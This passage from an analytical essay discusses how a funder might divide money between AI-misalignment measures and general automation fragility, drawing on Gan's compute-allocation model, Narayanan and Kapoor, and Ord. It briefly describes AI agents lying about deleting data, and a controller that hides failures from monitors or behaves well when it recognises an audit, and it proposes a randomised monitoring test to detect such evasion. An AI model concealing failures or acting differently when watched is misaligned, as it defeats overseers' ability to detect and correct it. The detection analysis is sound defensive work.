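*s*/*a*F + *s*/*a*A > 1.

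Dividing by *s* gives 1/*a*F + 1/*a*A > 1/*s*. Since 1/*a* is the cost of a fixed proportional cut in a risk, the shared measure must cost less than the two specialised ones combined. The middle row of the table above also follows their pattern, combining the shared measure with one specialised measure.

Their results on timing are harder to apply to AI. Hausken and colleagues compare games in which the defender moves first, the terrorist moves first, or both move at once. A side whose costs are low enough relative to its opponent's prefers to move first, because it can then deter the opponent entirely. A power company moves first if it installs safeguards before training the controller, but this may not deter a controller that can try again with almost no effort. The price rule seems safer to apply to AI, since it appears in a model with a strategic opponent and in one without.

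### What other people already pay for

Others are usually already spending on these risks, and a funder's best split depends on how much they spend on each. Suppose, in the same example, that companies already spend 6 units on fragility and 1 on AI-specific measures. If the funder adds 10 units, the best split of the combined 17 is 7.3 for fragility and 9.7 for AI-specific risk, so the funder should put 8.7 of the 10 into AI-specific measures. If the initial risks are the same but companies instead spend 1 unit on fragility and 8 on AI-specific measures, the funder should put 7.3 of the 10 into fragility.

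A funder needs to know which safety measures others would pay for anyway. Companies have a commercial reason to buy reliability when they suffer the losses themselves. After Knight Capital's trading losses, a trading firm should not need a grant to connect its capital limits to its order system. A grid company loses sales in a blackout and pays for the repairs, so a charity that bought it a second sensor might only save the company the expense.

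Companies have less commercial reason to prevent harm that falls on others, as it did when CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed its customers' computers. Suppose a blackout would cost a power company £2 million and its customers £18 million, and a £3 million safeguard would prevent it. Buying the safeguard would leave the company £1 million worse off, but the company and its customers together would be £17 million better off. Regulation or legal liability can lead the company to buy the safeguard without a funder paying for it.

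A company also cannot lose more than it owns. For a firm worth £1 billion, a disaster that does £100 billion of damage is no worse than one that does £1 billion, so it has a reason to prevent only a hundredth of the loss. This limit applies to both sources of risk. Companies are likely to pay to prevent frequent, moderate failures, but to spend too little on preventing rare, enormous ones. They will probably also underpay for work that mostly benefits their competitors, such as sharing incident reports.

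AI developers have some commercial reason to pay for alignment, because customers don't want an agent that deletes their data or lies about it. But customers also want an agent that keeps going when a task is difficult. Anthropic's decision to leave some training exercises out of Claude Mythos 5 shows that usability can take priority over alignment. Commercial spending on alignment may therefore address the failures users notice but do less about those that appear only under unusual pressure.

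Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

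These percentages can't be compared directly because they have different bases. If research used three-quarters of a developer's computing power, 6% of research computing would be about 4.5% of the total. A pledge also doesn't show what was spent. The figures leave out salaries, university and charitable research, and what grids, banks and airlines spend to keep ordinary automation working. They give a rough idea of one part of AI-specific spending at one company, but we can't use them to decide which of the two sources the world neglects more.

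### Who should give up the computing power?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where a developer should get more computing power for safety. The developer could take it from customers, who would get less service, or from capability research, which would delay better AI models. His model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At the start, capability research uses 50% of the computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%.

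The model assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this period. Part of the danger builds each month a capable model is in use, and the rest comes from each increase in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger in proportion, much as spending does in the simple model above. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns in knowledge, so raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds learning by only about a fifth.

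Taking computing power from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives, so it reduces danger 25% more than taking the same amount from customers. But it also delays the end of the period, when capability research no longer needs its half of the computing power and customers can have it. The choice therefore depends on how much of that freed power customers could use. Gan finds that taking computing power from customers is better if they would end up with more than 63.5% of the total, and that taking it from research is better below that share.

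The table gives the lowest risks he found with a plan that can change the shares at eleven points during the period. The first column shows the value of the services customers give up, as a percentage of what they would have received over the 18 months.

| Services given up | Customers provide all the extra power | Research may also provide some, and customers can later use all the freed power | Research may also provide some, and customers can later use none of it |
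|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

At the smallest sacrifice, it hardly matters whether research contributes, and timing matters much more. Keeping safety research at a constant 14.8% of computing power lowers the risk only to 57.7%. The better plan starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less because the early models are less useful to them.

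The results also suggest that the simple model overstates the benefit of large budgets. When customers provide all the power, giving up 11.5% of services cuts the cumulative danger over the period to about 51% of its original level. If each further sacrifice of that size cut the remaining danger by the same proportion, giving up three times as much would reduce it to about 14%. In Gan's model, the danger falls only to 32%. Such quickly diminishing returns are a reason to move on to other measures sooner.

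Whether capability research or customers should give up computing power depends on quantities that nobody knows well. Gan finds that if capability research starts with more than 64% of the computing power, research should give some up regardless of how much customers can use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, serving paying customers made up no more than 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for other uses. Gan takes this as a sign that the power should come from research. However, the 73% includes free users and the company's own everyday use, so research's share could be below 64%. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as he assumes, the answer reverses and the power should come from customers, even if they could use none of the freed power.

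Gan then asks what a regulator should do before knowing how well safety research works. He tries 13 versions of the technology and picks a fixed split by minimax regret, which minimizes the worst shortfall from the best choice. At the smallest sacrifice, in the ten versions where safety research does not also make models more capable, this split comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed split on the same list of options. Where safety research does make models more capable, the shortfall can reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed power. A funder could therefore pay someone to study whether a safety project also speeds up capability research, which may be worth more than measuring precisely how productive the project is.

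The risk percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40%. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the best customer-funded plan lowers it to about 14%, and the 63.5% threshold does not change. The model also includes only one developer and represents its rivals with a 12-month limit on delay.

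The only danger in the model is misalignment, so it can't be used to decide how much to spend on fragility. It does suggest that the two kinds of spending need not always compete for the same money. A developer's chips can't be turned into relays and line sensors, and a power company's maintenance budget would buy very little alignment research. A regulator could require developers to put more computing power into safety and require grid companies to install independent relays. The two rules would compete mainly for the regulator's staff and attention, and for what customers are willing to pay. A charity or government with unallocated money does have to choose how to divide it between the two sources, and it should first work out what such rules would already require companies to buy.

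## What should be done if the probabilities cannot be trusted?

Allocating a budget according to average returns requires a probability for each source of risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can supply a usable one for an AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider the ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic that an estimate is sound, and argue that none works for human extinction caused by AI.

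### Where a probability could come from

Most risk estimates come from a reference class, a record of similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction through AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main unknowns are whether developers will build a superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and that none of these classes helps anyone judge either.

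A precise model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones because the system is purely physical. AI risk is harder to model because it depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI. Some forecasters assume that a human-level AI would need about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is a weak basis even for predicting when such an AI will arrive, and it doesn't address the chance that people would lose control of it.

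In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates models the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and warns that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. A model like this shows which assumptions matter, but its inputs are still guesses.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their probabilities for rare events can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor demonstrate this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Their forecasts differ only for the rarest events, and then only slightly. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts. The number needed grows roughly as 1/*ε*⁴, where *ε* is the lowest figure the cautious forecaster will give.

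Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety, and perhaps to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for calling an event impossible is unlimited if the event happens, but the penalty for overestimating a rare event is small. An unsure forecaster therefore does better to give a figure near the top of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimation too, but leave them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI.

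### How far do forecasters disagree?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The median specialist forecaster gave 0.38%.

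The estimates of 0.25% and 12% differ by a factor of 48. In the simple budget model, a disagreement that large would shift about 6.5 of the ten units, compared with 1.2 for a twofold disagreement.

More recent forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive also differ widely. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), collects several of them.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central estimate | Range |
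|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | 2026–2027 | Not given |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Toby Ord | AI able to take over the world, with science advancing twice as fast | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Not given |

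Kokotajlo and Ord each assign an 80% probability to their range. The milestones differ, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. The dates affect which measures would be ready in time, but none of them gives the chance of a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so a charity or a power company could use them. But they argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies much more strongly to a licensing law than to a research grant, which restricts nobody.

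### Policies that help whatever AI turns out to be

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, an approach they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens. It means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. They prefer it to precaution and risk analysis, which require knowing the risks before anyone uses the technology, and to liability, which requires proving what caused the harm.

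They sort resilience policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government. The third consists of direct defences, such as early warning systems and legal protection for researchers. They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expect them to help however AI develops. The fourth contains policies, such as open model releases, whose effect depends on what AI turns out to be.

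A policy can help in every future and still be a poor use of money. A grant to local newspapers would probably do some good whether or not AI is dangerous, but the same money might prevent far more harm if spent on relays or alignment research. A funder who knows that a policy is "no regret" still doesn't know how much good it would do. One reader also replied to an essay on probabilities that a policy should be helpful on balance whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

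Their approach does give funders a sensible order of work. They should look first for shared measures, since these need the least agreement about probabilities, and then check that the measures are effective enough to justify the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor also think compromise is healthy in research funding, where each camp can have its own programme, but they expect it to fail in disputes over who may have powerful AI, where a government cannot partly release a model.

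### The odds behind every split

A funder who refuses to estimate probabilities still has to divide the money, and any division is the best one only for certain odds. Suppose just one of the two sources is real and nobody knows which. The budget is again 10 units, and *a* is 0.3 for both sources. If *x*A units go to AI-specific measures and *x*F to fragility, the split is the best one when

(odds that AI-specific risk is the real one) × (AI-specific stakes / fragility stakes) = *e*^(*a*(*x*A − *x*F)).

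The table turns those odds into percentages.

| Units to AI-specific measures | Implied chance that AI-specific risk is real, equal stakes | Implied chance if AI-specific stakes are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% or less | 0.5% or less |
| 2 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 50% | 9% |
| 8 | 86% | 38% |
| 10 | 95% or more | 67% or more |

If an AI catastrophe would be ten times worse, an even split isn't neutral, because it suits someone who thinks AI-specific risk has only a 9% chance of being the real one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an implied figure isn't a belief, and that a government might have other reasons for an even split, such as fairness between the two camps. They would be right, but people who would lose from a bad split can still ask why the government chose it.

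The objection is therefore right that a funder can't avoid weighting, but it doesn't make anyone's forecast reliable. The table is most useful for ruling things out. Someone who can't choose between 5% and 30% may still be confident that 0.5% is too low. If the stakes are ten times larger, any chance from 5% to 30% supports giving between 3.9 and 7.4 units to AI-specific measures.

### Minimax regret

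Some decision rules don't need a probability. One is minimax regret, which Gan applied to a regulator's choice. Under this rule, the regulator chooses the split with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight.

In the either-or case with equal stakes, the answer is to spend 5 units on each source. The loss is 1 with no spending and 0.22 with an even split. Spending the whole budget on the real source would have reduced the loss to 0.05, so the regret from an even split is 0.17 whichever source is real. Any other split has a larger regret in one of the two cases.

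If the AI-specific stakes are ten times larger, minimax regret allocates about 7.8 units to AI-specific measures, while minimising the average loss at even odds allocates about 8.8.

| Units to AI-specific measures and fragility | Loss if only fragility is real | Loss if only AI-specific risk is real | Largest regret | Average loss at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.22 | 2.23 | 1.73 | 1.23 |
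| 7.80 and 2.20 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 8.84 and 1.16 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The two rules differ because minimax regret excludes the loss that no split could have prevented. An AI-specific loss of 0.50 would remain even if all ten units went to AI-specific measures, while the unavoidable loss from fragility is only 0.05. At even odds, the expected-value rule makes the two remaining losses equal, at 0.71 each. Minimax regret equalizes only the avoidable parts, which leaves a larger AI-specific loss.

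Choosing the minimax split raises the average loss by about 5% and cuts the largest regret from 0.66 to 0.47. That seems a reasonable trade-off for someone who has no idea of the odds. An expected-value calculation would give the same split if the chance that AI-specific risk is real were about 35%, so the minimax rule also has an implied weighting.

Minimax regret has other weaknesses. It still requires an estimate of the stakes, which may be as controversial as the probability. It also doesn't use evidence about likelihood, so the recommendation would be the same 7.8 units whether everyone agreed that AI-specific risk had a 1% or a 99% chance of being real. It therefore works best as a starting point, before there is any evidence worth using.

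Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact. Ord means the feeling of having wasted years on a project that AI made obsolete, not the formal rule of minimising regret. But part of his point applies to the rule too, because a decision can turn out badly without having been wrong at the time.

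Worley (2019) also argues, in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, that trusting an alignment method that fails could be catastrophic, whereas rejecting one that would have worked mostly causes delay. When researchers must make an assumption they cannot verify, he recommends the one least likely to lead them to trust a method that fails. This gives funders a reason to ask for stronger evidence before cutting AI-specific spending than before raising it.

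### What would it be worth to know?

A funder can also spend money on finding out which source of risk is real. In the either-or case with equal stakes and even odds, a funder who learned this for certain could do as well by spending 5 units on the real source as by splitting 10 units evenly between the two. Finding out would therefore be worth up to 5 units, or half the budget.

Real tests make mistakes. The next table assumes a test that is equally accurate whichever source is real.

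| How often the test is right | Most it is worth paying, out of 10 units |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 |
| 70% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.4 |
| 95% | 4.3 |
| 100% | 5.0 |

A test that is right 80% of the time is worth less than a third as much as a perfect one, because a funder who only partly trusts the result still has to hedge.

An audit's value also depends on the kind of error it makes. Suppose an audit finds AI-specific risk in 60% of the cases where it exists and never raises a false alarm. It is also right 80% of the time at even odds, but it is worth about 2.1 units because a positive finding is conclusive. If the system can recognise the audit and behave well during it, the detection rate may fall towards zero, and the audit's value with it.

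Information could hardly be worth more than half the budget here, because the case assumes that one kind of spending is completely wasted. If the AI-specific stakes are ten times larger, the funder is already spending mostly on AI, and certainty is worth only about 3.2 units. Certainty is worth even less when both sources of risk are real. If, as before, fragility has an initial risk of 2 and AI-specific risk is equally likely to be 0.5 or 7.5, learning which figure is right would be worth about 1 unit. The average is enough to choose a split, so Bates's warning about averages applies more to describing the risk than to dividing the money, though the spread still determines how much to pay for better information.

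### Evidence that could separate the two

Debate among forecasters is unlikely to produce this information. Few participants changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, and a follow-up study traced many disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather fund research on how people actually misuse AI and how it fails in practice, because the AI Incident Database draws on news reports. They also suggest joint studies by researchers who disagree.

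Rerunning an incident while changing one condition at a time, as Anthropic did, can show whether the incident required a system that pushed against its limits. Where failures occur is also evidence, because chance failures should be equally common whether or not anyone is watching, while strategic failures should be concentrated where nobody is.

The power company could test this on its own grid. It picks half its lines at random and openly connects their sensors to the control room, then hides recorders on all of them. If overloads are due to chance, about half should begin on the openly watched lines. If the controller is avoiding detection, suppose 90% would begin on the others. Eight of the next ten overloads begin on the unwatched lines. That result is about 4.4 times as likely if the controller is avoiding detection:

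(0.9/0.5)⁸ × (0.1/0.5)² ≈ 4.4.

The test fails if the controller learns about the recorders or if the watched lines differ from the rest in some other way, so the company should pick those lines at random. It would also miss a controller that behaves well until the stakes are higher. But the test is cheap and doesn't require anyone to interpret the controller's internals.

### Early risks and slow measures

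Some measures take years to work. A power company can install a relay within months, but a new research field may need a decade. Wiblin reports that Ord compares the situation to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

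In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says a book needs about five years to have much effect, and he thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, so a slow measure like this is better than a quick one if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good. If the chance were 50%, it would have to do more than twice as much. This reasoning suits a single event that makes later work useless. But blackouts can happen in any year, so a safeguard that takes five years to build also prevents none during those years.

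Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for giving early risks more weight than their probability alone would justify. If AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on its safety, so an extra year of work now adds less to the total. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he expects the chance of solving it to rise with the logarithm of the work done. One more unit then adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total work the problem will receive. The value of a unit of work on early AI relative to late AI is

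(*p*S / *p*L) × (*n*S / *n*L) × (*r*L / *r*S).

S stands for AI within 20 years and L for AI in the following 50. The probability of each is *p*, and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Median guesses from a few colleagues made work on S about 3.3 times as valuable as work on L (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), even though S seemed much less likely.

A second version of Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that work done now attracts more work later. It puts the value of work on early AI relative to late AI at 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable. He expects the truth to lie between the two versions. The guesses varied enough that using a different person's could reverse the answer, and they are now eleven years old. If early and late AI were equally likely and the other figures unchanged, the ratios would be 15 and 3, both favouring early AI. The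 other figures have surely changed too, since far more people work on AI safety now than in 2015.

Waiting also has advantages. In *The timing of labour aimed at existential risk*, which Cotton-Barratt was answering, Ord argues that we see distant problems poorly, so research done too early may address the wrong risk, or a part of it that others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done when he was writing was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He made exceptions for work that changes the direction of a whole effort, improves an organisation or brings in more people, because such work achieves more the earlier it starts. Research that has to proceed in stages may also need an early start.

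When Ord wrote, a survey of experts gave 2040 as the median date for human-level AI, more than 25 years away. His own median of 2038 for transformative AI is now only 12 years away, so growth has less time to produce results and direct work is more urgent. He still sees a case for slow projects. He thinks governments prepare too little for early AI, while people who already work on AI safety may prepare for almost nothing else. A reply to *broad timelines* on the forum LessWrong accepts the wide range of dates but argues that most people should still focus on early AI.

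### Keeping some money back

Commitments that are hard to reverse keep a funder from responding to new evidence. Suppose the either-or case has equal stakes and even odds, and the company expects to learn for certain in a year which source is real. It could spend 5 units on each source now, or spend 2.5 on each and hold the other 5 for whichever source proves real. Holding 5 back would leave a risk of 0.47 during the first year and 0.11 afterward, compared with 0.22 throughout if the company spent everything now. Waiting is better only if less than about 32% of the total danger falls in the first year.

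If there is only a 50% chance that the answer arrives, and the company otherwise splits the 5 units evenly, the limit falls to about 19%. Ord doubts that the uncertainty about when AI will transform the world will be resolved before it happens, which is a strong reason not to hold everything in reserve. It makes sense to hold a reserve for a particular test with a known date, but much less sense to wait for experts to agree.

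Some measures are also easier to reverse than others. The company can loosen a limit on the controller's commands in an afternoon, but it can't recover the cost of a substation or easily rebuild a research team it has dismissed. When the odds are unclear and two measures are expected to give similar protection, the one that is easier to undo is the better investment.

### A rule for revising the split

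The company can begin with the minimax regret split and move money as evidence arrives. Let *r* now stand for how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if AI-specific risk is the real source than if fragility is. The number of units to move towards AI-specific measures is

ln(*r*) / (2*a*).

A negative answer means moving money towards fragility. With *a* at 0.3, the rule gives these shifts:

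| Evidence | *r* | Units to move |
|---|---|---|
| The controller passes an honesty test that a dishonest one would pass 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.2 towards fragility |
| Eight of ten overloads begin on unwatched lines | 4.4 | 2.5 towards AI-specific measures |
| An audit with a 50% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate reports concealed overloads | 10 | 3.8 towards AI-specific measures |

A clean test hardly changes the budget, because a dishonest controller would probably have passed it too. The company should estimate *r* before it sees the result, since it is easy to dismiss an unwelcome finding afterwards as weak evidence. The shifts can be added together only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so ten incidents with the same cause should count roughly as one. No shift can take a source's budget below zero.

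The company should shift money for measures it can quickly undo as soon as the evidence arrives. It should wait for a second, independent piece of evidence that points the same way before it shifts money for long commitments or makes any cut in AI-specific research that would break up a team. If the company started at 5 units each, the overload result would raise the AI-specific share to about 7.5 units. The company could free up the 2.5 units by postponing new sensors while keeping the existing relays, which it would need again if the next ten overloads were spread evenly.
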